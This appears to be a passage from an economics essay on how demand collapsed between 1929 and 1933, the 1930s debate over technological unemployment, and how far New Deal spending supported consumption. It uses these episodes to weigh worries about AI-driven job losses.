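The Fed could cut its rate by about 3.75 percentage points before reaching zero. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the labor share would have to fall from 60% to about 42% to lower the natural rate by that much. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that rate cuts could offset a moderate shift of income to owners, though probably not the near-disappearance of wages.

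### Enough spending, but no income

A central bank could fully maintain total spending and still leave many people unable to buy. Lower interest rates help someone who has lost a job only if the extra spending leads an employer to hire them. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, extra spending can always lead to that hiring, because there is some real wage at which firms will employ everyone.

But that wage might be too low to live on, or firms might have no use for the skills of the people they laid off. Cook warns that unemployment caused by AI may not mean the economy has spare capacity, in which case lower interest rates would mostly raise prices. Barr describes a possible "jobless boom", with rapid growth and a large share of the population essentially unemployable, and says monetary policy cannot fix lasting changes of this kind. In one scenario from Warsh's November speech, growth stays above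 its long-run average while automation pushes up unemployment, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026).

A rate cut might do little for the couple with the mortgage. If they could refinance at 3%, their monthly payment would drop from $1,800 to $1,265. But a bank has little reason to refinance people who have lost half their income and owe more than their house is worth. If they lost the second job too, they could not pay even the lower amount. They would need new work or a transfer, and a central bank that lends money and buys bonds provides neither directly. Fornaro and Wolf would add employment subsidies to low interest rates, but the subsidies would reach only people whom firms still want to employ.

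## What made demand collapse between 1929 and 1933

Between 1929 and 1933, total spending in the United States fell by almost half. People who compare automation with the 1930s often treat this as the great example of firms running out of customers, and many Americans at the time blamed machines for it. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* and the bureau's related series show how large the collapse was:

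| | 1929 | 1933 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross domestic product, in dollars of the time | $104.6 billion | $57.2 billion | −45% |
| Real GDP, in 2017 dollars | $1,191 billion | $877 billion | −26% |
| Price level (2017 = 100) | 8.8 | 6.5 | −26% |
| Real consumption (2017 = 100) | 6.6 | 5.4 | −18% |
| Real private investment, in 2017 dollars | $125 billion | $28 billion | −78% |
| Compensation of employees | $51.4 billion | $29.8 billion | −42% |
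| Corporate profits | $10.8 billion | −$0.2 billion | wiped out |
| Labor share of domestic income | 49.5% | 52.6% | +3.1 points |

Unemployment rose from 3.2% of the labor force to 24.9%. Law & Liberty's *Causes of the Great Depression* reports that 37 cities and three states defaulted on their debts.

Output and prices fell together, which points to a lack of spending. If the economy had lost much of its ability to produce, goods would have become scarce and prices would probably have risen. A Saylor Academy textbook similarly argues that technological progress might explain the boom of the 1920s, but that technological regress cannot explain how prices and real wages behaved in the Depression.

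Investment fell far more steeply than consumption, and in 1932 it was 84% below its 1929 level. Households cut back most on things they could put off buying. Purchases of new cars dropped from 4.5 million in 1929 to 1.1 million in 1933, according to The New York Review of Books. But consumption had been so much larger than investment that it still accounted for most of the drop in spending. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Gross Domestic Product in Current and Real (1996) Dollars* shows annual spending falling by $47.3 billion, including $31.6 billion in consumption and $14.8 billion in investment.

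Profits vanished along with investment, as Kalecki's identity implies. When one firm stops ordering machines, another loses the sale but still has most of its costs. In *Recent Corporate Profits in the United States*, Fabricant (1934) found from large corporations' published accounts that their profits were lowest in the first quarter of 1933. The labor share rose only because profits fell even faster than pay. By an older measure in *Labor's Share in the National Income*, it rose from 58.1% to 74.1%. Workers were still far poorer because total income had fallen so much.

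### Banks, money and gold

In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the depth of the Depression on a fall of about a third in the money stock, which consisted mostly of bank deposits. Suppose banks hold $10 in cash for every $100 of deposits. If nervous customers withdraw $100 and keep it at home, the banks lose cash that had supported $1,000 of deposits. To restore the ratio, they call in loans and sell bonds. Borrowers and bond buyers pay the banks from their own accounts, and deposits shrink by $1,000 in all. The public holds $100 more in cash, so the money stock falls by $900. Households and firms short of money then spend less.

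More than 9,000 American banks failed between 1929 and 1933, and each wave of failures gave other banks' customers a reason to withdraw their cash. The Federal Reserve could have supplied that cash by lending to banks or buying bonds on a large scale. Friedman and Schwartz called its response "inept", according to *The Economics of the Great Depression*. The failures also made depositors and bank shareholders poorer, which probably reduced consumption further.

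When a bank fails, its knowledge of its borrowers is also lost. A shopkeeper who has repaid loans there for 20 years may look like any other risk to a new lender. Bernanke (1983) argued in *Non-Monetary Effects of the Financial Crisis* that the financial disruptions of 1930–33 made credit scarcer and more expensive, which reduced demand by more than the fall in the money stock alone would have. Creditworthy firms could not fund projects, and households could not borrow to buy houses. Falling prices made this worse through the debt deflation that Fisher described. Bernanke thought these effects helped explain why the Depression was so long and deep.

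American banks alone cannot explain why so many countries had a depression at once. In *Golden Fetters* (1992), Barry Eichengreen attributes this to the gold standard, under which central banks promised to exchange their currencies for gold at a fixed price. A country losing gold had to raise interest rates or let its money stock shrink, but a country gaining gold did not have to do the opposite. When the Federal Reserve raised rates in 1928 and 1929 to restrain speculation in shares, gold flowed to the United States and other countries had to tighten too.

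The gold standard then hurt the United States. Britain left it in September 1931, and investors who feared that the dollar would be next exchanged dollars for gold. The Federal Reserve responded by raising its lending rate from 1.5% to 3.5% in October, during a banking crisis. Countries that left the gold standard early generally recovered sooner than those that stayed on it.

In a later survey of such international comparisons, Bernanke concluded that they had greatly strengthened the case for monetary shocks as a major cause of the Depression. He suggested that the worldwide monetary collapse from 1931 may have been a jump from one self-confirming situation to another. Nobody gains by rushing to withdraw money while people trust banks and currencies, but once people expect others to rush, each has a reason to go first. Bernanke also found evidence that slow-moving wages helped turn the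 monetary collapse into lost output, but said that economists still could not explain why wages had not fallen faster with so many people out of work.

### Why spending fell before the banks did

Bank failures don't explain the first year of the Depression well, because the first big wave came only in the last months of 1930. Real GDP in 1930 was already 9% lower than in 1929, and investment was 32% lower.

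Peter Temin made the fall in short-term interest rates a central objection to Friedman and Schwartz in *Did Monetary Forces Cause the Great Depression?* (1976). If people had cut their spending because money was scarce, they should have competed to borrow it and pushed rates up. Temin pointed to an unusually large drop in consumption in 1930, which the usual effects of income and wealth could not fully explain. Friedman's supporters could reply that falling prices made the real cost of borrowing higher than those rates, though this depends on whether people expected prices to keep falling.

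The economist Christina Romer argued that the stock market crash of October 1929 mattered partly because it made people uncertain about their future incomes, which reduced consumption. A family unsure of next year's pay can keep its old car, but it cannot put off buying food. Consistent with this, spending on durable goods fell 17.6% in 1930, according to national accounts figures reported by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. In *The Nation in Depression* (1993), Romer stresses shocks to demand inside the United States rather than shocks from abroad.

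These accounts are compatible. Tight money and the crash can explain how the downturn started, while bank failures and the defense of the gold standard can explain why it continued past 1931, when an ordinary recession might have ended. Economic historians still disagree about how much each factor contributed.

Layoffs and lost sales also fed each other in this period, as Martin Ford and Citrini fear they would under automation, but this loop mostly spread a slump that other causes had started. Firms in 1930 were laying people off because orders had fallen, whereas the firms in Citrini's scenario start laying people off while business is good.

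### The theory that too few people could afford to buy

Many people in the 1930s thought the causes of the collapse went back further. Marriner Eccles, a Utah banker who led the Federal Reserve under Roosevelt, later compared the 1920s to a poker game in which a few players had won most of the chips. The others could stay in the game only by borrowing, and when their credit ran out, the game stopped.

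The argument behind the comparison begins in the 1920s, when new machines cut firms' costs but wages rose slowly and large companies did not pass on all the savings in lower prices. Profits grew, and owners invested them in factories that could produce even more goods. Workers could not afford all of these goods, so they bought cars and radios on instalment plans. When workers stopped taking on new debt, firms found that they had built too much capacity. The New Deal's purchasing-power doctrine incorporated this explanation.

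Parts of it are true, since top incomes did grow faster than others during the 1920s and instalment debt did spread. The labor share was also low in 1929, at 49.5%, almost the same as the 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. But the official series begins in 1929, so it does not show whether the share had been falling.

Most economic historians do not treat unequal incomes as the main cause. Temin rejected the theory because consumption had not been falling relative to national income in the 1920s, as it should have been if the rich were taking purchasing power out of circulation. The timing also fits the theory poorly, since inequality grew gradually while sales were rising.

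The effect also looks too small. Suppose that by 1929 another 5% of national income had gone to rich people, who spent 40 cents less of each dollar than everyone else. Consumption would have been about $2 billion lower, and a multiplier of 2 would have raised the loss to about $4 billion a year. Actual spending fell by $47 billion. Even in Fornaro and Wolf's model, output falls by 7% in the slump, compared with the actual fall of 26%.

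Inequality may still have made the economy more fragile. If rich people's spending depended on share prices and poorer people's on credit, both could drop suddenly. But it would still have taken a crash or a credit squeeze to set off the collapse.

### Did machines take the jobs?

Keynes popularized the phrase "technological unemployment" in 1930, and it became widely known over the next few years. Some of the job losses from new technology were easy to see. Cinemas dismissed their musicians when films came with recorded sound, and telephone companies installed dials that let callers connect without an operator.

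The most dramatic version came from Technocracy, a movement led by Howard Scott, who presented himself as an engineer. In 1932 Scott and a small group working at Columbia University claimed that machines were replacing human labor so quickly that an economy based on wages and prices could not survive. They wanted engineers to run industry and to replace money with certificates based on energy. Newspapers covered the movement heavily for a few months. Critics then showed that some of its figures were badly exaggerated, reporters questioned Scott's credentials, and the university cut its ties in January 1933.

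Harry Jerome's *Mechanization in Industry*, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published in 1934, was much more careful. Jerome began the work in the 1920s, partly to find out whether limits on immigration encouraged employers to use more machines. He could document how much labor particular machines saved in particular plants. It was harder to establish how many displaced workers had found jobs elsewhere, perhaps because cheaper goods had raised sales.

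The federal government studied the subject through the Works Progress Administration (WPA), which gave jobs to unemployed people. From 1935 its National Research Project, under David Weintraub, produced dozens of studies of productivity and employment in industries and on farms. Weintraub calculated that production in 1937 would have to be about 20% higher than in 1929 to return unemployment to its 1929 level, because output per worker had risen and more people wanted jobs. Real GDP in 1937 was only about 5% higher. In January 1940 Roosevelt told Congress that the country had still not found a way to employ the workers whom efficient industry no longer needed.

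Two histories describe how the argument ended. Gregory Woirol's *The Technological Unemployment and Structural Unemployment Debates* (1996) shows that economists never settled it. They lacked data to separate people displaced by machines from people laid off because of weak demand, and they lost interest when the war brought jobs back. Amy Sue Bix's *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?* (2000) follows the public debate. Business leaders and scientists campaigned hard, including through exhibits at world's fairs, to persuade Americans that machines created more work than they destroyed.

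Later data make it fairly clear that machines did not cause most of the job losses of 1929–33. Firms cut investment by more than three-quarters, so they could hardly have been replacing a fifth of the labor force with new machines. Output fell by roughly a quarter, about as much as employment outside farming. If machines had simply taken over the work, output would have held up.

During the Depression, the labor share rose and corporate profits disappeared. This is evidence against the version of the machine theory in which displaced workers stopped buying and so dragged output down. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, which has this mechanism, the labor share falls while the owners keep their income. The evidence is not conclusive on its own, because profits usually fall faster than wages in any recession.

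The strongest evidence comes from comparing decades. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), the economic historian Alexander Field calculated multifactor productivity growth in the private economy outside farming. Multifactor productivity is output relative to labor and capital combined, so it rises when firms get more out of the workers and equipment they already have.

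| Average growth per year | 1919–29 | 1929–41 | 1941–48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.27% | 2.35% | 1.71% |
| Multifactor productivity | 2.02% | 2.31% | 1.29% |

Firms reduced the labor needed for each unit of output almost as quickly in the 1920s as they did after 1929. Yet unemployment in 1929 was only 3.2%, so most workers who lost jobs to machines in the 1920s must have found other work, or other people had taken jobs in their place. The slightly faster rate of labor saving after 1929 therefore cannot explain the mass unemployment of the early 1930s.

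*Believe it or not! The 1930s was a technologically progressive decade* uses the Library of Congress catalogue to measure technological change between 1909 and 1949. It finds that progress slowed in the early 1930s, but the slowdown does not seem to have contributed significantly to the Depression. Progress then sped up remarkably after 1934 and helped the recovery.

### Why output recovered before jobs did

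Several changes help explain Field's figures, which are surprising because people remember the 1930s for idle factories. Factories were finishing their conversion to electric power, with small motors replacing the shafts and belts that had driven machines throughout a building. Companies kept hiring researchers, and the number of people in industrial research rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940 (Field 2026, *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*). New roads, bridges and airports made transport and distribution more efficient. Railroads had little money to invest, so they reorganized to get more out of the track and trains they already had.

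The result depends on which years one compares. John Kendrick, whose data Field used, had compared 1929 with 1937 and found slower productivity growth than in the 1920s. Field objects that 14.3% of the labor force was still unemployed in 1937, and that productivity tends to look worse when firms operate below capacity. By 1941 unemployment had fallen to 9.9%, and only 2.5% of U.S. military spending for 1941–45 had taken place, so firms had had little time to learn new methods from wartime production.

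The economist Robert Gordon adjusted the figures to reflect how long firms kept old buildings and equipment in use, and his revised estimates put the fastest productivity growth in 1950–64 instead. Field doubts the adjustment because worn-out machines probably did less work than new ones. Either way, productivity clearly grew quickly during the Depression.

This growth made it harder to bring jobs back. If output per hour grew at its average rate of 2.35% a year, firms in 1937 could have produced 1929's output with 17% fewer hours of work. Real GDP was about 5% higher than in 1929, so they would have needed about 12% fewer hours. The labor force had grown by roughly a tenth. This calculation is rough because productivity did not grow evenly, but it shows how output could pass its 1929 level while millions of people were looking for work. Shorter working weeks spread the available hours among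 more people.

The standard unemployment figures somewhat exaggerate how slowly employment recovered because, as Darby objected in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, they count people in federal work-relief jobs as unemployed. Counting them as employed lowers the unemployment rate by 4 to 7 percentage points in 1934–41, and to 9.2% in 1937. That is a fair way to classify people who were working for pay, but it doesn't show that private employers were ready to hire them.

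Another explanation for the slow recovery, from Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian, is that New Deal policies let firms fix prices and pushed wages too high for employers to hire more people. Field replies that higher productivity justified a considerable part of the rise in wages. An employer could pay workers more without losing money if each worker produced more and somebody bought the extra goods.

Machines therefore did not cause the collapse, but the people who blamed them were partly right about the recovery, because rising productivity meant that restoring the sales of 1929 would still leave many people without work. It did not make those people permanently unemployable. About as many people were working in 1941 as in 1929, and they produced 33–40% more, according to a review of Field's book at Econlib (2011). Government spending on the war then closed the remaining gap between what the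 economy produced and what it could produce. By 1944 unemployment was close to 1%, although the armed forces had also taken more than 11 million people out of the civilian labor market.

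## What the New Deal spent to support consumption

When Roosevelt took office in March 1933, many of his supporters believed the country could make plenty of goods but consumers had too little income to buy them. This purchasing-power doctrine was older than the Depression. Its best-known American proponents were William Trufant Foster, a former college president, and Waddill Catchings, who ran Goldman Sachs.

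### The purchasing-power doctrine

Foster and Catchings set out their theory in *Business Without a Buyer* (1927), which Reviving Growth Keynesianism's *Introducing Foster and Catchings* (2021) quotes at length. They gave two reasons why consumers cannot buy everything industry makes. Firms that expand output do not raise their payments to people in proportion, and people save part of what they receive. In what Foster and Catchings called the "dilemma of thrift", every household and firm has good reason to save, but a saved dollar leaves a dollar's worth of goods unsold unless something makes up the difference.

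Suppose firms make $100 worth of goods, pay out $90 in wages, interest and dividends, and keep $10 as profit. If households save $8, they buy only $82 worth of goods. Firms and the government can fill the gap by spending $18 on new factories and public works. Foster and Catchings thought such spending had filled it for most of the previous 15 years. But new factories produce more goods, which also need buyers.

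Both of their reasons are ultimately about saving, since money that firms don't pay out is corporate saving. The theory is therefore close to Malthus's and faces the same question of why investment would not absorb the savings.

Foster and Catchings argued that even if every employer copied Henry Ford, wages would not be high enough, or prices low enough, for people to buy all that industry could produce. In *The Road to Plenty* (1928), they proposed a federal board that would collect statistics and have the government borrow and spend whenever consumers' incomes fell short. Senator Robert Wagner of New York gave copies of the book to his staff and dozens of colleagues.

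Their most important convert was Marriner Eccles, the Utah banker who used the poker analogy. He testified on 24 February 1933 in the Senate Finance Committee hearings printed as *Investigation of Economic Problems* (1933). Eccles told the senators that the country had solved the problem of production, needed no more capital for the present, and now faced "purely" a problem of distribution. He said large companies had surplus funds but hired nobody because they had no customers. Each company protected itself by dismissing workers and cancelling orders, which made things worse for business as a whole. This is the demand externality that Falk and Tsoukalas modelled in 2026, except that Eccles's firms were reacting to a slump that had already begun.

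Eccles also thought that printing money would not help unless it reached consumers. The total of currency and bank deposits had fallen by 22% since 1929, but the average deposit now changed hands 16 times a year instead of 45. He asked for five measures:

- a $500 million gift to the states for relief of the unemployed
- $2.5 billion in cheap loans for public works
- higher farm prices through limits on production
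- cheaper farm mortgages
- a settlement of the war debts that European governments owed, preferably by cancelling them

The gift and loans Eccles proposed came to $3 billion. He estimated that unemployment was costing the country about $2 billion of income a month, so he was asking for about six weeks of lost income. He said that an extra $1 billion for cotton and wheat farmers would create $10–15 billion of purchasing power. That would require everyone to spend at least 90 cents of each extra dollar, with nothing lost to taxes or imports. He had based the figure on the turnover of bank deposits, which also counts share purchases and payments between firms.

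For the longer run, he wanted high taxes on incomes and inheritances, a minimum wage, unemployment insurance and old-age pensions. In his memoir, *Beckoning Frontiers* (1951), he wrote that mass production requires mass consumption, which depends on how a country distributes its wealth.

By 1935 the doctrine was part of federal law. Congress declared in the findings clause of the National Labor Relations Act (formally *An Act To diminish the causes of labor disputes*) that workers' weak bargaining position worsened depressions "by depressing wage rates and the purchasing power of wage earners". Wagner, who sponsored the act, had warned of "the widening gap between wages and profits" in his *Speech on the National Labor Relations Act* (1935), reprinted by Teaching American History. The clause is weaker evidence of what Congress believed than it looks, because Congress also had a legal reason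 to include it. The Constitution let Congress regulate commerce between states, so a law about unions had a better chance in court if Congress could tie low wages to a loss of trade.

### Higher wages and prices by law

The first way to raise consumers' incomes cost the Treasury very little. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933, each industry wrote a code with minimum wages and maximum hours, and in return the government exempted it from the antitrust laws. While the codes were being negotiated, Roosevelt asked employers to sign a general agreement that set a minimum wage of 40 cents an hour for most factory workers and a 35-hour week. The act also gave workers the right to organize. *Unions Under Recovery Administration*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes collective bargaining as an integral part of the plan to increase purchasing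 power, and the wish to settle labor's old grievances as an equally strong motive. The codes lasted until May 1935, when the Supreme Court struck them down.

Employers paid the higher wages and could pass the cost on to their customers. Suppose payroll makes up 60% of a factory's costs and wages rise by 10%. If the factory and other firms raise their prices by 6%, the factory's workers can buy nearly 4% more, while a pensioner or an unemployed person on a fixed income can buy almost 6% less. Total spending rises only if the workers spend more of the money than the people who lost it would have. The codes also made it easier for firms to raise prices by more than their costs had risen.

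The government also tried to raise farmers' incomes through prices. Congress passed the Agricultural Adjustment Act to relieve the emergency "by increasing agricultural purchasing power", according to the Congressional Record (1933). It became law on 12 May 1933, the same day as a $500 million fund for relief grants and a program to refinance farm mortgages. Three of Eccles's five measures had therefore passed in some form within three months of his testimony.

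The government paid farmers to grow less so that prices would rise. In the summer of 1933, cotton growers plowed up about 10 million acres, usually for $7–20 an acre. A tax on mills, meatpackers and other processors funded the payments, and consumers paid much of it through higher food and clothing prices. The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement in January 1936, and Congress then paid farmers from general revenue to conserve soil. Sharecroppers were among the people most likely to spend any extra income, but Southern landlords often kept money meant for them, or evicted them because working less land took fewer people.

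The Fair Labor Standards Act introduced the minimum wage only in 1938. It started at 25 cents an hour and rose to 30 cents in October 1939. Grossman's *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938* reports that the act covered industries with only about one-fifth of the labor force. The Economic Policy Institute's *Celebrating 75 Years of the Fair Labor Standards Act* cites an official estimate that the act would raise pay for almost 700,000 workers. If each had gained 5 cents an hour for a 44-hour week, together they would have earned about $80 million more a year, or 0.1% of GDP.

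### Public jobs

The New Deal spent the most on jobs, and paid for them largely by borrowing. The Civilian Conservation Corps (CCC), which ran from 1933 to 1942, sent young men to live in camps, where they planted trees and built trails. They earned $30 a month, and the corps sent about $25 of it to their families, who were mostly on relief. Enrollment peaked at roughly half a million in 1935.

The Public Works Administration (PWA) had much more money. The recovery act gave it $3.3 billion, according to EBSCO, or nearly 6% of GDP in 1933. Time's *Industry Recovery Act* reports that Roosevelt could give states and cities money for roads, sewers and bridges without requiring the projects to pay for themselves. But Harold Ickes, who ran the agency, examined each project carefully, and spending started slowly. The PWA worked through private contractors who paid normal construction wages, and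 much of the money went on steel, cement and machinery. The spending therefore supported investment as much as consumption, though the suppliers also paid wages.

With winter approaching, Roosevelt used part of the PWA's money to set up the Civil Works Administration (CWA) in November 1933. By January 1934 it employed about 4.3 million people, roughly one-twelfth of the labor force. They repaired roads and schools, at first for about $15 a week. Half came from the relief rolls, and the rest only had to be unemployed. Roosevelt worried about the cost and creating a permanent class of dependents, and closed the program by the end of March.

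Its successor, the Works Progress Administration (WPA), employed about 8.5 million people between 1935 and 1943. Enrollment peaked at 3.3 million in November 1938, when around 10 million people had no regular job. Normally only one member of a household could enroll, and from 1939 anyone who had worked for 18 months straight had to leave temporarily. Pay averaged a little over $50 a month. The government set it above cash relief but below private pay for full-time work, so that people would leave when they found something better. A WPA family could buy food and pay rent, but it could not spend as much as a family with an ordinary wage, which averaged about $100 a month in 1935.

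### Relief, the bonus and pensions

The relief fund of May 1933 went to the Federal Emergency Relief Administration (FERA), which gave the states about $3 billion by the end of 1935. Eccles had insisted on gifts rather than loans because a state that had to borrow would cut relief "down to a point of starvation". Senator David Walsh of Massachusetts objected that rich states should look after their own poor. Eccles replied that unemployment had destroyed much of what the states could tax, and that only the federal government controlled the money system.

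Local officials visited each family, estimated its needs and paid part of the shortfall in cash, grocery orders or wages for relief work. The average payment rose from about $15 a month per family in 1933 to about $30 in early 1935, when about 20 million people depended on relief.

Veterans of the First World War received the largest single payment. In 1924 Congress had promised them a bonus payable in 1945, but in January 1936 it overrode Roosevelt's veto and decided to pay at once. That June, more than 3 million veterans received an average of about $550 each in bonds they could cash immediately. The government borrowed the money, about $1.8 billion.

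The permanent transfers began slowly. Under the Social Security Act of 1935, states set up unemployment insurance funded by a payroll tax on employers. Most states did not pay benefits until 1938 or later, and a typical benefit was about $11 a week for up to 16 weeks. The act also funded half the cost of state pensions for needy elderly people, and these pensions averaged about $20 a month. Retired workers who had contributed were to receive $10–85 a month for life, but the first monthly checks went out only in 1940, as The Saturday Evening Post's *Old People Still Want Their ‘Ham and Eggs’* (2023) notes.

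### How large the programs were

The shares of GDP in this table are approximate, partly because the government's accounting year then ran from July to June.

| Program | Years | Spending in a high year, share of GDP | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry codes | 1933–35 | almost none | 22 million workers |
| Farm payments | from 1933 | 0.8% | 3 million farmers |
| Minimum wage | from 1938 | almost none | 700,000 workers |
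| CCC | 1933–42 | 0.6% | 500,000 at peak |
| PWA | 1933–43 | about 1% | 600,000 on building sites at peak |
| CWA | 1933–34 | 1.4% | 4.3 million at peak |
| WPA | 1935–43 | 2.4% | 3.3 million at peak |
| Relief grants (FERA) | 1933–35 | 2.6% | 20 million, including families |
| Veterans' bonus | 1936 | 2.1% | over 3 million |
| Unemployment insurance | mostly from 1938 | 0.5% | 800,000 in an average week of 1939 |
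| Pensions for the needy | from 1936 | 0.5% | 1.9 million in 1939 |
| Pensions for retired contributors | from 1940 | under 0.1% | 220,000 in 1940 |

These percentages cannot be added to get a yearly total, because the programs peaked at different times and some replaced others. Total federal spending was about 8% of GDP in Herbert Hoover's last full budget year, which ended in June 1933, and ranged between 8% and 11% for the rest of the decade.

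That was a large change for a government that had spent about 3% of GDP in 1929, but it was small compared with the $47 billion fall in GDP. The federal deficit was $2.6 billion in Hoover's last year, mainly because tax revenue had dropped. It rose to $3.6 billion the next year and peaked at $4.3 billion in the year of the bonus. Even the peak deficit would have needed a multiplier of 11 to make up for the whole fall in GDP. The deficit's $1.7 billion increase from Hoover's last year to the peak was less than 4% of that fall.

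### Was the purpose to sustain consumption?

For most of the decade, supporting consumption was only one purpose among several, and Roosevelt often gave it up when it conflicted with another. He had promised in his 1932 campaign to cut federal spending by a quarter. One of his first laws, in March 1933, cut veterans' benefits and federal employees' pay, which reduced the incomes of people who would probably have spent the money. He then kept emergency spending in a separate budget and promised to balance the ordinary one.

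Roosevelt also preferred work programs to cash relief, although a dollar from either would buy the same groceries. In January 1935 he called relief "a narcotic, a subtle destroyer of the human spirit" and told Congress that the federal government "must and shall quit this business of relief". Two years earlier, Senator Thomas Gore of Oklahoma had challenged Eccles by suggesting that all such government schemes were "narcotic". To raise consumption alone, cash would have been quicker and cheaper, because work programs needed tools, materials and supervisors. But the WPA also built roads, schools and airports, and many of the unemployed resented charity.

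The veterans' bonus came closest to simply giving consumers money to spend, and supporters in Congress argued for it partly on those grounds. Roosevelt rejected that argument when he vetoed an earlier version in 1935, and said that veterans who were fit to work had no better claim to the money than other citizens.

Social Security at first took money away from consumers. From January 1937 workers and employers each paid 1% on the first $3,000 of a worker's yearly wages. The old-age fund collected about $765 million that year and paid out about $1 million, in small lump sums. The new tax and the end of the veterans' bonus together took roughly $2.5 billion a year out of household incomes and company accounts compared with 1936, nearly 3% of GDP. Roosevelt also cut the WPA's rolls by about a third between early 1937 and the autumn, and the budget for the year to June 1938 came close to balance.

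The economy fell back into a severe recession that year. In April 1938 Roosevelt asked Congress for several billion dollars in new spending and loans, and told the public that the country was suffering from "a failure of consumer demand because of lack of buying power". Eccles, by then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had been making that argument for five years. *Marriner Eccles, Chairman of the FRB* (Israelsen, 1985) summarizes his view that a government, which doesn't work for profit, has to spend more when business spends less.

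### The thirty-hour week

Congress also considered two plans that went further. In December 1932 Senator Hugo Black of Alabama introduced a bill to ban from interstate trade any goods made by people who worked more than five days a week or six hours a day. *Thirty-Hour Week*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that Black hoped to create 6 million jobs and that the Senate passed the bill by 53 votes to 30 on 6 April 1933. Black presented the bill as an alternative to relief and a way to spread purchasing power, according to *Black Thirty-Hour Bill*, but opponents said it would spread misery.

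They had a point, because the bill limited hours without setting pay. Take a factory where 100 people work 48 hours a week for 50 cents an hour. At 30 hours each, it needs 160 people for the same output. Its payroll is still $2,400 a week, but each worker earns $15 instead of $24. To protect weekly earnings, the factory would have to pay 80 cents an hour, which would raise its labor costs by 60%. Even with an unchanged payroll, spending might rise a little if the newly hired workers had been the poorest and spent everything they earned.

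Roosevelt doubted Black's plan, and the Senate vote led his administration to draft the recovery act instead. The House never voted on Black's bill. In August 1935 the Senate voted 61 to 23 against substituting the bill for another measure (Voteview, 1935). The 1938 act instead set a 40-hour week by 1940.

### A pension that people had to spend

The other plan came from Francis Townsend, a doctor in Long Beach, California, who proposed it in a letter to a newspaper in 1933. He wanted the government to pay $200 a month to every citizen aged 60 or over who stopped working and spent the whole pension in the United States within 30 days. A 2% tax on every business transaction would fund it. *The Townsend Plan*, an analysis on the Social Security Administration's website, reports that within two years more than 2.2 million people had joined Townsend clubs.

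Townsend told Congress that his proposal was "only incidentally a pension plan", in testimony printed in the House Ways and Means Committee's *Economic Security Act* (1935). He said old people would restore prosperity for everybody by vacating 4 million jobs and creating 8 million more through their spending. He also expected machines to do nearly all the world's work one day, and he offered the plan as a permanent answer. Whenever new machines put more people out of work, Congress could lower the pension age to 59 or 58. Of the decade's major proposals, Townsend's came closest to the present argument about automation.

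The economist Witte (1935), in *Why The Townsend Old Age Revolving Pension Plan Is Impossible*, estimated that pensions for 10 million people would cost $24 billion a year, when national income in 1933 was $46 billion. The plan's 2% tax would raise at most $8 billion, a third of that cost. For the plan to pay for itself, as its supporters promised, every pension dollar would have to change hands 50 times in a month. Witte added that people under 60 would lose about as much spending money as the pensioners gained.

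According to the analysis on the Social Security website, moving $200 from a worwho spends it to a retiree who spends it has no effect on total activity. That holds only if both spend the same share. If taxpayers would have spent 90 cents of each dollar and pensioners spent all of it, the plan would have added $2.4 billion of spending before any multiplier. That is a small gain from a plan that would have halved the incomes of everyone under 60. The 30-day rule would also have been easy to get around. A retired farmer who received $50 a month in rent could have lived on the pension and saved the rent without breaking any condition.

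Roosevelt opposed the Townsend Plan. The Social Security Administration's *The Townsend Plan Movement* cites some evidence that he brought forward Social Security partly to head it off. Townsend's followers were bitterly disappointed with the benefits, since a worker who averaged $100 a month for 40 years would get only $35.

In California, a rival campaign called "Ham and Eggs" promised $30 every Thursday to people over 50. The state would issue its own paper money instead of raising a large tax. Under the version put to voters in 1938, anyone holding one of these dollars would have had to stick a two-cent stamp on it each week to keep it valid, which gave people a reason to spend the money quickly. Voters rejected the plan that year and again in 1939.

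## How far New Deal spending raised consumption

The country never tried the Townsend Plan, so evidence on whether state spending can support consumption must come from the smaller programs that did run in the 1930s. Real GDP rose by 43% between 1933 and 1937, faster than in any other four peacetime years since at least 1869, according to Hausman (2013) in *Fiscal Policy and Economic Recovery*. Consumption rose by 30%. But the country had also left the gold standard, prices had stopped falling and the banks had reopened, so the spending may not have caused the growth.

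### Deficits that hardly grew

A government's deficit grows in a slump even if the government doesn't change its spending or tax rates. Suppose it spends $10 a year and taxes income at 10%. When national income is $100, the budget balances. If income drops to $60, revenue drops to $6 and the government has to borrow $4 to cover the same spending.

In 1956 the economist E. Cary Brown estimated how much federal, state and local budgets would have added to demand at full employment. Capitalism Magazine's *The New Deal and Recovery, Part 3* (2020) quotes his finding that this contribution would have been clearly larger than in 1929 in only two years, 1931 and 1936. Veterans received large payments in both years, including government loans in the spring of 1931 worth about 1% of GDP, borrowed against their future bonus. In the other years, tax increases offset much of the new spending. Brown concluded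 that fiscal policy had failed to bring recovery "not because it did not work, but because it was not tried".

If budgets added so little, something else must explain the growth. Romer (1991), in *What Ended the Great Depression?*, credits the money supply. She looked for changes in policy that had nothing to do with the state of the economy, and settled on two. In 1920 federal spending plunged because the First World War was over, and an inexperienced Federal Reserve raised interest rates too far. In 1937 the veterans' bonus had ended, Social Security taxes had begun, and the Federal Reserve had tightened credit without meaning to. A recession followed each time. The swing in the budget was nearly four times as large in 1920 as in 1937, yet the recession after it was slightly milder, so the budget can't have mattered much. Two recessions gave Romer two equations, which she solved for two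 multipliers:

extra growth next year = 0.823 × extra money growth − 0.233 × rise in the budget surplus.

"Extra" means above the normal rates of the mid-1920s, and the surplus is a percentage of gross national product (GNP), a measure close to GDP. The money supply grew by almost 10% a year between 1933 and 1937, about 7 percentage points more than normal. By this formula, that adds nearly 6 points to growth in a typical year. The budget tightened by 2.2% of GNP in 1937, which subtracts only half a point from growth.

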